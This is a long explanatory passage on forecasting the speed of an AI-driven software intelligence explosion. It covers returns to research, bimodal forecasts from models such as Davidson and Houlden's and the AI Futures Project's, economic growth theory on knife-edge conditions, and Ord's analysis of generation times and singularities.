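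Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as growth that keeps accelerating as A goes to infinity, which distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from temporary acceleration. If r is constant, the distinction makes no difference, because a process that is accelerating now will always accelerate. If software has a ceiling, every acceleration is temporary, and no real process could strictly meet the definition. The practical question is how r behaves over the range of abilities that AI will pass through.

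Davidson and Houlden assume in their simulations that r drops by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Counting in doublings, r then falls below 1 halfway to the ceiling if it starts at 2, and a sixth of the way there if it starts at 1.2.

Suppose that r starts at 1.2, λ is 1, and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, a gain of about a billionfold. Under this rule, the first ten doublings take 7.9 units of time, not much more than the 6.3 in the table. But the pace never exceeds about 1.4 times its starting value, and the next ten doublings take 89 units. If r stayed at 1.2, the equation would reach infinity after 9.2 units. Because r falls, software at that point is about 2,500 times better than at the start, and progress is already slowing. The process starts above the threshold and ends below it, so neither "explodes" nor "stalls" describes it well.

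A more distant ceiling would leave room for a much larger explosion, and nobody knows where the ceiling is. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it is between 6 and 16 powers of ten above the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They reason partly from the human brain, which learns from far less data than it could probably use, and they admit that much of the estimate is guesswork. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect a ceiling just above the human level, since humans are presumably only the first animals clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. The assumption that r falls in a straight line is also a guess, and a different shape would change the point where progress starts to slow.

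Human choices could also keep growth near exponential, as they kept COVID-19 near its threshold. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might put up barriers when AI progress feels too fast and remove them when it feels too slow, but they offer no evidence that AI developers would behave this way.

### A fast start

The returns to research determine how the pace of software progress changes after automation, but not the initial pace. Davidson and Houlden consider an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

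In the model, an eightfold speed-up divides every duration by eight. Ten doublings at r = 0.8 then take 3.1 times the old doubling time, compared with 3.3 times for ten doublings at r = 2 without the speed-up. A fizzle that starts fast can therefore produce a thousandfold gain sooner than an explosion that starts at the old pace.

Eth and Davidson work through a more extreme fizzle, in which the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. The first year brings 30 doublings, or about five years of progress at the rate they estimated for 2025. The second year brings about a year and a half of progress at that rate, and the third about one year. Progress slows from the first week, but most of the change arrives before institutions that work on a yearly cycle could respond.

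The speed-up might also come gradually. Weaker AI systems will have accelerated research before full automation, and they will have found many of the easier improvements, which would leave a smaller jump and a lower r. When Davidson and Houlden spread the speed-up over several years instead of applying it all at once, their main conclusion was still that software progress alone would probably fit three years of recent AI progress into one year, but was unlikely to fit ten.

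## When uncertainty about returns gives a forecast with two peaks

Nobody knows r exactly, so a forecaster has to start from a probability distribution over r and work out what it implies for AI progress. The forecast can have two peaks even if that distribution has only one, depending on how the growth equation turns values of r into outcomes and which outcome the forecaster asks about.

### From returns to outcomes

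A change of variables converts the distribution of r into a distribution of outcomes. The equation maps each small range of r to a range of outcomes, which receives the same probability. That probability is spread thinly where a small change in r changes the outcome a lot, and is concentrated where even a large change in r makes little difference. The density of the outcome is therefore the density of r divided by the slope of the outcome plotted against r.

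This example assumes that the logarithm of r follows a bell curve, with r having a median of 1.2 and a 90% chance of lying between 0.4 and 3.6. The median and range come from Davidson and Houlden. With λ set to 1, each doubling of software takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. The example also assumes that software stops improving after 30 doublings, a gain of about a billionfold. The forecast is for the number of doublings after a period ten times as long as the first doubling.

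At r = 0.5 software has doubled about 3.5 times by then, at 0.8 about 6 times, at 1 exactly 10 times and at 1.05 about 12 times. Anything above roughly 1.17 has already reached the ceiling. The bell curve then gives these probabilities:

| Doublings completed | Values of r | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Below 0.70 | 21% |
| 5 to 10 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 18% |
| 10 to 15 | 1.00 to 1.10 | 6% |
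| 15 to 20 | 1.10 to 1.14 | 2% |
| 20 to 25 | 1.14 to 1.16 | 1% |
| 25 to 30 | 1.16 to 1.17 | 0.5% |
| 30 (the ceiling) | Above 1.17 | 52% |

The forecast has one peak at just under four doublings and another at the ceiling. Gains from a thousandfold to just short of a billionfold have a combined probability of only 9%. Probability is spread thinly over that range because small changes in r make a large difference there. Raising r from 1.15 to 1.16 adds 3.3 doublings, about fifty times the 0.07 added by raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. Every value of r above 1.17 gives the same result, the ceiling.

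This argument for two peaks is better than the common one because it needs only a weaker premise, that we know r too poorly to place it inside a narrow band. The common argument's third premise was that the returns are unlikely to lie near the threshold. The bell curve here doesn't satisfy that premise, since it puts a 25% chance on r being between 0.8 and 1.25. The forecast still has two peaks because only values between 1.00 and 1.17 lead to middling outcomes, and the forecaster's uncertainty is much wider than that.

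But "stall" is a poor description of the lower group, which includes gains from a few-fold to a thousandfold. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, the first doubling takes about eleven days, so all of these gains happen in a little under four months.

### The horizon, the ceiling and the measure

The second peak takes time to appear. After two initial doubling times, the same belief puts 90% of its probability between 1.5 and 3.1 doublings, with a single peak near 2. Growth can reach the ceiling that early for hardly any value of r, because even if each doubling took half as long as the last, 30 doublings would take almost the whole period.

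Raising the ceiling from 30 doublings to 60 lowers the chance of reaching it only from 52% to 51%, because an exploding process gets through the extra doublings almost at once. The higher ceiling also moves the upper peak from a gain of a billion to a gain of a billion billion.

How software approaches the ceiling matters much more. The example keeps r constant until progress stops dead. Davidson and Houlden instead let r fall by an equal amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. They also think that adding AI researchers speeds up research much less than λ = 1 implies, with a median of 0.3 for the parameter that plays the role of λ in their formula for doubling times. The next table applies these changes to the same bell curve, with the same ceiling and horizon:

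| Doublings completed | Constant r, λ = 1 | Falling r, λ = 1 | Falling r, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 39% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 to 25 | 9% | 28% | 42% |
| 25 to 30 | 52% | 27% | 13% |

With falling returns, the forecast still has two peaks, but the dip between them is shallow. If λ is also set to 0.3, most of the probability forms a single hump, with only a small bump near the ceiling. The belief about r is the same in all three columns, so a forecaster who thinks outcomes between the peaks are very unlikely has to defend a view about how returns decline, and there is very little evidence about that.

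Asking a different question can remove the second peak. In the earlier case of constant returns with λ = 1, we can ask how long ten doublings will take instead of how many will fit into a fixed time. The answer is never less than about 2 initial doubling times, however high r is. The forecast has a single peak at about 3, a median of 6.3, and a very long tail, with a 25% chance of more than 31 and a 10% chance of more than 800. Low values of r gave similar answers when the question was how far software had got, but they give very different answers here. Both forecasts are correct, so a forecast of where AI will be in a given year can have two peaks even when the forecast of when it will pass a given level has only one.

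A long tail remains even if r is certain to be above 1. Li and colleagues calculate this tail for the date of the singularity, using a bell curve on log r that matches a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094 from Chan and colleagues. That curve gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. Far out in the tail, doubling the wait halves the chance of exceeding it, because the wait is inversely proportional to the distance between r and 1, and the bell curve allows that distance to be arbitrarily small. The average wait is therefore infinite, even though every case in the average ends in a singularity. Li and colleagues stress that their figures check the calculation and do not validate the curve they chose.

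Readers can also easily mistake a probability near one half for a forecast with two peaks. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He describes progress in AI efficiency as "on the knife-edge", meaning that his estimate of the returns to it, 1.07, is close to the threshold. His 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. If his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale, that interval implies a 38% chance that returns are between 0.8 and 1.25. Sorting the simulations into explosions and non-explosions produces two groups of about equal size, but it could do so even if every simulation were very close to the threshold.

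### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden made the other main quantities uncertain too. Each run of their model draws the initial speed-up (2 to 32 times) and the starting value of r (0.4 to 3.6) at random from distributions that are flat on a log scale. It also draws the distance to the ceiling, with every value from 6 to 16 powers of ten equally likely.

For each doubling, the run then adds the time taken to the total, works out the time for the next doubling, and lowers r a little. It stops when software reaches the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months and had supplied half of all AI progress, with computing power supplying the rest. Three years of ordinary AI progress therefore correspond to six years of progress from software alone, or 24 doublings.

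In 57% of runs, software alone delivered at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it delivered at least ten. It delivered at least three years of progress within four months in 41% of runs, and at least ten in 12%. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

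The three-year result depends little on the threshold in r. If the pace jumped at the start and then stayed constant, as it would if r were always 1, a jump of six times or more would be enough for three years of progress in one. Davidson and Houlden's distribution gives such a jump a probability of 60%. The returns matter more for the ten-year result. With a constant pace, that result requires a jump of at least twenty times and a ceiling at least ten years of progress away. These occur together about 10% of the time, whereas the full simulation produces the ten-year result 18% of the time.

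So the initial speed-up deserves at least as much scrutiny as r. Davidson and Houlden drew on several sources for it. Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers implying that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. Researchers' separate estimates of each source of the gain implied 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below all of these, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

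Less evidence supports the ceiling. They assume that training the first AI that can automate AI research takes 10<sup>28</sup> arithmetic operations, compared with an estimated 10<sup>24</sup> for a person's lifetime of learning. They widen this gap of four powers of ten to a range of two to six, then add four to ten more for ways software could learn better than a brain. For instance, better data might make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and fundamentally better learning algorithms might add another factor of 3 to 30. Their combined guesses gave a range of 4 to 14 powers of ten, but they cut the top to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice.

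Critics object that a simulation built on such numbers looks far more rigorous than it is. Nothing in the argument shows that better data could make learning 300 times as efficient but not three million times. A reader who sees only the 60% and the 20% could easily think they were based on measurements.

Davidson and Houlden concede much of this. They call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation", warn of "garbage in, garbage out", and provide an online version where readers can enter their own values. The defence is that even rough evidence can change a forecast. For example, if AI training already looked nearly as efficient as human learning, the estimated room for improvement would be several powers of ten smaller. An explicit model also lets a critic see which guess matters. These are good reasons to build the model, but they don't make its percentages reliable or answer the objection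 about the ceiling.

The percentages deserve limited weight, but they show no gap in the middle of the distribution. The best year brings less than three years of progress in 43% of runs, between three and ten in 39%, and more than ten in 18%. Groups this wide could hide a dip, but falling returns and a low value of λ both make one less likely. Drawing the speed-up and the ceiling at random does too, because it spreads out any peak that a fixed ceiling would produce.

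### The AI Futures takeoff forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a larger model, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. It covers the years before full automation as well as the takeoff, and it lets the supply of computing power grow. Its takeoff runs from an "automated coder", which can replace a leading company's whole coding staff, to superintelligence, which exceeds the best human experts by twice the gap between those experts and the median professional.

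In this model, a takeoff accelerates mainly through research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI's taste improves as AI gets better, while new ideas get harder to find, and the balance between the two has the same role as r in simpler models. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, improvements in taste alone make successive doublings faster in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

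The same parameters give a 26% chance that the takeoff lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three. That leaves a 17% chance that it lasts one to three years and a 57% chance that it lasts longer. These figures fit a forecast with a peak in the first year and a long tail, which is the expected shape for a forecast of how long it takes to reach a given level. They give no evidence of a second peak among the slower takeoffs, though they don't rule one out.

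The AI Futures Project says its new model is less "binary" than the one behind *AI 2027* because it gives less probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. It attributes this mainly to the growing supply of computing power. If the supply keeps growing, a takeoff that would have stalled from poor returns with a fixed number of chips can still reach superintelligence, only later. Very fast takeoffs became rarer mainly because the group changed how it estimates whether software progress will be self-reinforcing.

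Later changes pushed in the same direction. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added the time needed to train a new model before anyone can use a software improvement, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. One of its three forecasters also adjusted the results by hand. He capped many of the slow takeoffs at ten, five or two years to allow for AI speeding up chip production, and gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum to allow for delays that the model might have missed. Both adjustments move probability from the extremes towards the middle, and both account for something that a software-only model leaves out.

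A model can be very sensitive to a parameter without producing two peaks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model because one parameter, which governs whether AI's progress on longer tasks speeds up, can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Such sensitivity spreads a forecast out. A single-peaked belief about a parameter produces two peaks only if the outcome also barely changes on both sides of the sensitive range, as it did below r = 0.7 and above 1.17 in the example with constant returns.

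### Two camps in one forecast

Disagreement between forecasters can produce two peaks even without a threshold. Suppose half of a group expects a takeoff of about one year and the other half expects about twenty, and each person's forecast is a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of a factor of two. Averaging the forecasts gives a curve with peaks near one year and twenty years, even though each person's forecast has a single peak. At four and a half years, halfway between the peaks on the log scale, the density is about a fifth as high as at the peaks.

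The average of two equally weighted bell curves of the same width has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If these forecasters were less confident, and treated a factor of five as one standard deviation, the two peaks would merge into one. So the dip in the pooled forecast depends on each camp's confidence as well as the distance between their central estimates.

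Takeoff forecasting may well be in this position. Davidson and Houlden describe a debate that had generally split between people who doubted there would be any intelligence explosion and people who expected an extremely rapid and sustained one. Their own view is in between. A forecast that pooled the views in that debate could be lowest near outcomes to which Davidson and Houlden give substantial probability.

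The large surveys of AI researchers don't show whether the field as a whole is split in this way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The median answer was "41–60%", as it had been in two earlier rounds since 2016. That median would be the same if nearly everyone thought the argument had an even chance of being right, or if half the respondents thought it almost certainly right and half almost certainly wrong. The full distribution of answers would distinguish these cases.

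Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years, and within thirty years, of machines first outperforming people at every task. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Someone who gave both answers would put 50% of the probability between two and thirty years, so their forecast would not have an empty middle, at least on that timescale.

Where two camps exist, a forecaster can combine their views by averaging either their forecasts or their estimates of r. Suppose one camp thinks r is about 0.5 and the other thinks it is about 2. Averaging their forecasts keeps both peaks, which makes sense if one camp is right and nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of r on a log scale gives 1, the middle case, which makes sense if each camp has noisy evidence about the same quantity and their errors partly cancel. The AI Futures Project faced a similar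 choice when it combined three methods of predicting the automated coder, and it averaged the forecasts. For one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, the choice made little difference because all three methods gave nearly the same answer.

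## Exact conditions in the theory of economic growth

Output per person in the rich economies has grown at a nearly steady rate for more than a century. In the growth equation, steady growth is the knife-edge between growth that fades and growth that explodes, so the keyhole argument implies that it should hardly ever happen. Economists have long debated whether steady growth requires an exact condition, and whether something in the economy keeps growth near the knife-edge.

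### Jones's objection to Romer's model

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, each researcher adds to the stock of knowledge, A, in proportion to its current size. In the semi-endogenous equation, this means β is 0 and the exponent on A is exactly 1. A fixed number of researchers then raises A by the same percentage every year.

Charles Jones objected in 1995 that nothing in the theory fixes the exponent at this knife-edge value. Robert Solow had made a similar complaint about models in which capital takes the place of knowledge, saying that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck" (quoted in Dalgaard and Kreiner 2003, *Endogenous Growth*).

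A century of steady growth requires less luck than Solow's remark suggests. The table shows how a growth rate that starts at 2% a year changes when the number of researchers is fixed.

| Exponent on A | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.05 | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 1.25 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.0% | Infinite |

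Historical statistics could hardly distinguish the middle three rows. The tolerance is this wide because an economy growing at 2% a year doubles only about three times in a century. Software that doubles every three months, the pace Davidson and Houlden assume, doubles three times in nine months. So the economy's steadiness over a century is weak evidence that AI progress would stay steady for even a few years.

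Jones had a second objection, which the table doesn't address. In Romer's model, the rising number of researchers in the twentieth century should have made growth accelerate, but it had not. Jones's semi-endogenous model avoids both problems, but only if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate.

### Growiec's theorems

Jones's revised model instead requires an exact condition on population growth. A population grows at a steady rate only if its yearly increase is exactly proportional to its size, which again means an exponent of 1. Solow doubted this condition too, since birth rates probably depend on population size.

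Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that any model that produces steady exponential growth contains at least one exact condition. Growiec (2010), *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, extends the proof to any sufficiently smooth growth pattern chosen in advance. Such patterns include S-curves, growth that slows down forever, and some kinds of faster-than-exponential growth.

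The proof starts with a model whose solution follows the chosen pattern and adds a tiny constant to one of its equations. The original path no longer solves the equations, and the altered model fails to produce the pattern however small the constant is. The models that do produce it are therefore as rare among all models as the points of a line are among the points of a sheet of paper.

He also proved that any model with unlimited growth can be given an arbitrarily small extra term that leads to a singularity if it is positive and to a ceiling if it is negative. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year. Adding one millionth of its square to its yearly growth makes it reach infinity after 495 years, while subtracting the same term makes it level off at 20,000. After a century, both paths are still within 0.04% of the original.

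Growiec suggests three ways to interpret these results and does not choose between them. Perhaps only finite periods matter, and economists should ignore the infinite long run. Perhaps exact conditions are unavoidable and therefore useless for criticising a model. Or perhaps economists should stop designing models to reproduce known patterns in aggregate data, and instead build them up from data on firms and people.

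The theorems weaken the keyhole argument whichever reading is right. If a particular S-curve needs an exact condition just as steady growth does, then needing one is no reason to think steady growth is less likely. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that "stall" and "explosion" are large families of paths, not particular ones, but gradual takeoffs are a large family too, and counting exact conditions doesn't show which family is more probable.

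### Growth that slows without stopping

*When economic growth is less than exponential* (Groth, Koch and Steger, 2009) describes one such family, called regular growth. Each year the growth rate falls by a percentage of itself equal to the growth rate times a "damping coefficient". With a coefficient of 0.5, a growth rate of 4% a year falls by 2% of itself, to 3.92%, after one year. A coefficient of 0 gives exponential growth, a coefficient of 1 adds the same amount every year, and an infinite coefficient gives stagnation. For every coefficient between 0 and infinity, the growth rate keeps falling but the growing quantity has no upper limit.

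In Jones's model with a constant number of researchers, the damping coefficient for knowledge is β. A small change in β therefore makes growth fade slightly faster or slower, with no jump from growth to stagnation.

Groth and his co-authors also fitted their formula to output per person in several rich countries after the Second World War. The damping coefficient ranged from 0.17 for Britain, where growth started at 2.3% a year in 1951, to 1.43 for Germany, where it started at 12.4%. On the German curve, growth falls to 1.3% after fifty years, by which time output per person has risen fivefold. On the British curve, growth is still 1.9%, but output has not quite tripled. Germany gained more despite the stronger damping because its growth started faster. They call the fit remarkable, but don't claim that the data favour their formula over an economy that settles into exponential growth.

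The family covers only half of the range that matters for AI. Groth and his co-authors leave out exponents above 1 because these imply infinite output in finite time, which makes no sense, although growth could still follow such an equation for a while. They also concede, in a footnote that credits Growiec, that they have reduced the number of exact conditions without removing them all.

Dalgaard and Kreiner loosen the condition differently. They argue that the exponent must be exactly 1 only because economists, for convenience, write the equation with a power of A. In a more general equation, growth can continue without a rising population as long as the growth rate of knowledge levels off at some positive value, whether returns to knowledge rise or fall before then. Like Groth and his co-authors, they rule out explosive growth from the start, so they cannot say how likely it is.

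They do mention one reason growth might level off, taken from the economist Martin Weitzman. New ideas often combine old ones, so the number of possible ideas grows explosively, but people can work through only so many of them. Automated researchers would loosen this limit, because it depends on human attention.

### Spreading research over more products

A looser condition makes steady growth less of a coincidence, but a mechanism that returns growth to its steady rate whenever it drifts would explain it better. Several economists proposed such a mechanism in 1998, in theories that Philip Trammell calls "second-wave" models. In these models, a larger population develops more products, so the research effort on each product stays the same (Trammell 2025, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*).

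Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, and ten researchers can improve a product by 2% a year. If the population doubles, each product has twice as many buyers, so profits rise and attract new firms. Each new firm invents its own product, because it needs a small monopoly to recover the cost of invention. Firms keep entering until 2,000 researchers work on 200 products. That is still ten researchers per product, so each product still improves by 2% a year.

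This works like the thermostat in the COVID-19 models, with profits in place of infections and new firms in place of caution. It would explain why growth has not accelerated as the number of researchers has increased. But the original versions also depend on an exact condition, that ten researchers keep improving the product by 2% a year no matter how good it already is.

Later versions are meant to remove that condition. Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth*, lets production rise more than proportionally with the factor that drives growth, and still finds steady growth for a "thick set of parameter values". Growth in his model returns to the steady rate from any starting point. Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, allow the economy's returns to firms' knowledge to be increasing, constant or decreasing. When returns are increasing, profits rise, more firms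 enter, and each firm's share of the market shrinks until its own return on research is constant again.

Peretto's result is compatible with Growiec's theorem, which allows any small change to a model's equations. Peretto keeps the equations and varies only the numbers in them, which is usually the more relevant test for a forecaster.

Massari and Peretto also estimated their model on data from many countries since the industrial revolution, and found increasing returns. If they are right, economies have been on the explosive side of a threshold for generations and have grown steadily anyway. But the estimate depends on their model, because they infer the returns from how quickly growth goes back to normal after a disturbance, and other theories could explain that speed differently.

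In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) explain that whether new firms keep growth stable depends on the cost of starting one. In their model, this cost rises in step with wages, and therefore with profits. If it rose faster than profits, the number of firms would fall behind the population, research per firm would grow, and growth would explode. They cite evidence that in the United States the number of firms has kept up with the population and the number of research workers per firm has stayed roughly stable.

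Other evidence counts against the older second-wave models. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found in 2020 that steady improvement takes more and more research even within individual product lines. Aghion and colleagues accept this finding. In their model each line eventually runs out of improvements, and a new kind of product with room to improve replaces it, as digital cameras replaced film cameras. When they fitted the model to American data and cut population growth from 1% a year to zero, long-run growth fell only from 2% to 1.78%. In Jones's model the same cut would eventually bring growth down to zero.

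### Trammell's objection

If spreading research over many products slows growth, then concentrating it should speed growth up. Trammell noticed that nearly all second-wave models imply this to an absurd degree. In the example, moving all 1,000 researchers to ten products would put a hundred on each, and those products would improve much faster. Consumers would lose variety, but these models assume that enough of the old products can make up for a lack of new ones. Taken literally, the models imply that an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough.

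Even a modest version is hard to believe. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the variety of goods in early modern times would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in consumption. Any country or large firm could have tried this. In Trammell's view, Peretto's models avoid the exact condition but make this problem worse.

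Trammell finds one exception, a 1998 model by Alwyn Young in which extra researchers on the same product add very little. Aghion and colleagues have since put an upper limit on how fast any product can improve, and they thank Trammell and Jones for pointing out the problem. The 2026 paper calls such severely diminishing returns empirically questionable, and notes that assuming them comes close to assuming the steady growth the theory was supposed to explain.

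Trammell sees two ways to keep the second-wave account, and they lead to very different forecasts for automation. Either there is a limit to how fast anyone can improve a given product, or economic growth has always been extraordinarily inefficient.

Trammell finds a limit on the speed of progress plausible, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Full automation would then make growth accelerate without reaching a singularity. If growth has instead been inefficient, automated researchers who coordinated well could concentrate on a few products and set off hyperbolic growth, even if they were no cleverer or more numerous than the human researchers of past generations. He thinks this is much less likely. His best guess is that ideas getting harder to find, as in Jones's model, accounts for most, but not all, of the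 fall in progress per researcher.

### Explosion or collapse over twelve thousand years

Steady growth is a recent pattern. Over the whole of human history, growth has sped up. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman modelled this longer record by adding random shocks to the growth equation, so that it gives a range of possible futures and their probabilities. When he fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, the exponent was above 1 and the median date for a singularity was 2047. In a fuller version, production can use up natural resources, and output can then collapse as well as explode. Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run, though he did not expect infinite output.

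Other hyperbolic fits give similar dates. Growiec cites Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted such curves to population and economic data with great accuracy and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. But von Foerster's population curve also fitted past data well, and it later failed.

Roodman's data are weaker than his mathematics. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has objected that figures for output before modern times are mostly guesswork. Data this rough can't show whether growth sped up continuously, as the equation requires, or in a few separate jumps, as Hanson believes. The equation also fits the best data worst, because world output has grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the two decades before. The long record is therefore some evidence that growth can leave a steady path, but it is a poor guide to when that will next happen.

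### Stabilisers after automation

A knife-edge argument fails if some mechanism holds growth near the threshold. So anyone who forecasts that AI will either stall or explode needs a reason to think that no such mechanism would still operate once machines do the research.

The one in Jones's model would not, because it depends on researchers coming from a human population, which better technology does not enlarge.

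The entry of new firms probably can't be relied on to stabilise AI growth. It works only if research is split among competitors who each need their own product, but an AI developer can put all its automated researchers to work on one model. Entry is also slow, since founding a company and building a product can take longer than several doublings of software. One sign of it working would be more separately developed leading models, without an increase in the research effort behind each. So far, the computing power used for each leading model has risen steeply, which suggests that the effect is weak in AI.

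A limit on how fast any one product can improve has the best chance of still holding once research is automated, because it doesn't depend on who does the research. A developer could measure it by putting ten times as many automated researchers on one piece of software and seeing how much faster it improves.

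## Growth faster than exponential that never becomes a singularity

Growth can accelerate for a time without heading for a singularity if no team can improve a product faster than some maximum rate. The growth equation, dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>, gives exponential growth when p = 1 and a singularity when p is any higher, with nothing in between. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Toby Ord argues that this gap comes from writing the rate of progress as a power of A. Other equations produce growth between the two, and he thinks the gap mostly disappears once a model includes the time that each round of improvement takes.

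### Laws between exponential growth and a singularity

Ord replaces the power with an unspecified function, so that dA/dt = f(A). Growth is faster than exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every fixed level. A singularity requires something stronger, that this integral be finite:

∫ dA/f(A), taken from A<sub>0</sub> to infinity

If a quantity A grows at rate f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). The integral of dA/f(A) from the starting level to infinity is the total time A needs to pass every level. If that total is finite, A passes every level before a fixed date. f(A) must also stay above zero, or growth would stop.

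When p is 2, each doubling of A takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only twice as long as the first. When p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so the total is infinite. If the rate is instead proportional to A·log A, the percentage growth rate rises by the same amount with every doubling, and the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n of a unit of time. The doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time has no limit. The first thousand take about 7 units and the first million about 14. This is doubly exponential growth, in which the number of completed doublings grows exponentially over time.

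Such growth isn't necessarily milder than growth with a singularity. In the earlier example that starts at 100 and at first grows by 10 a year, the quantity with p = 1.1 reaches one trillion after ninety years. With the same start and initial growth, a quantity that grows in proportion to A·log A (using natural logarithms) reaches about 130 trillion in that time, and it remains larger until less than four years before the other becomes infinite.

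A law of this form could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the same form in 2003. He found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord admits that only a narrow range of laws give growth faster than exponential without a singularity. A rate proportional to A·(log A)<sup>2</sup> leads to a singularity, and a little duplicated work or a slight rise in the difficulty of ideas could bring growth back below exponential. He says this kind of growth would be little more than a footnote if improvement were continuous.

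### Improvement in steps

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound gets louder in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to cross the gap. The steps in AI development are much longer, because somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one pass around the loop its generation time.

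If every pass takes the same time, a singularity is impossible however large the gains, because only finitely many passes fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, adding A<sup>2</sup> at every pass gives doubly exponential growth, whereas the same rule in continuous time gives a singularity.

A singularity therefore needs passes that get shorter, and Ord proves exactly what is required. If T<sub>n</sub> is the length of the nth pass and ΔA<sub>n</sub> is the gain it brings, A has a singularity if and only if

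- the sum of all the T<sub>n</sub> is finite, so that infinitely many passes fit into a finite time; and
- the sum of all the ΔA<sub>n</sub> grows without bound.

A singularity requires the lengths of the passes to add up to a finite time and A to grow without limit, and neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the passes take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>, then A goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth pass takes it to a number with 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the lengths add up to infinity. If the passes are very slightly shorter, at 1/n<sup>1.01</sup>, and the nth pass adds only 1/n to A, both conditions hold and A reaches infinity after about 101 units of time.

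The theorem is correct, but the second case also shows that knowing a process has a singularity can tell us little about its growth in the years before it. Halfway to its singularity, that process has added only about 69 to its starting value, while the process without a singularity passed any number of practical interest within about two units of time.

Forecasters can easily confuse generation time with doubling time. If each generation takes a month but the first brings one doubling, the second two, and the third four, the doubling time falls from a month to two weeks to one week and keeps falling. Growth is faster than exponential, but there is no singularity because each generation still takes a month.

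### Solomonoff's example with a shortest step

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years, and he imagined AIs taking over the research behind this trend. Once speeds double, the AIs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky's calculation with 18-month doublings has the same structure.

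The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the passes can add up to a finite time even if the speed-up isn't exponential. The total is finite if the nth generation of machines is n<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first, but infinite if it is only n times as fast.

Now suppose that no step can take less than a month. The first five steps take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in all. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but takes a month, as does every later one, so growth is exponential from then on. By the end of year five there have been 18 doublings, an increase of about 260,000 times. The table repeats the calculation for other limits.

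| Shortest possible step | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a billionfold gain | Doublings by the end of year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | Infinitely many |
| 1 day | 4.0 | 4.1 | 376 |
| 1 week | 4.0 | 4.4 | 60 |
| 1 month | 4.3 | 6.0 | 18 |
| 3 months | 5.3 | 10.3 | 9 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 17.0 | 6 |

Any limit removes the singularity, but a limit of one day delays the billionfold gain by less than three weeks. The 376 doublings under the one-day limit would multiply speed by a number with 114 digits, so some physical ceiling would stop the process long before they were complete. A limit of six months makes the billionfold gain take more than four times as long. As with the returns to research, the exact threshold matters only to whether speed becomes infinite, and the practical result changes smoothly with the size of the limit.

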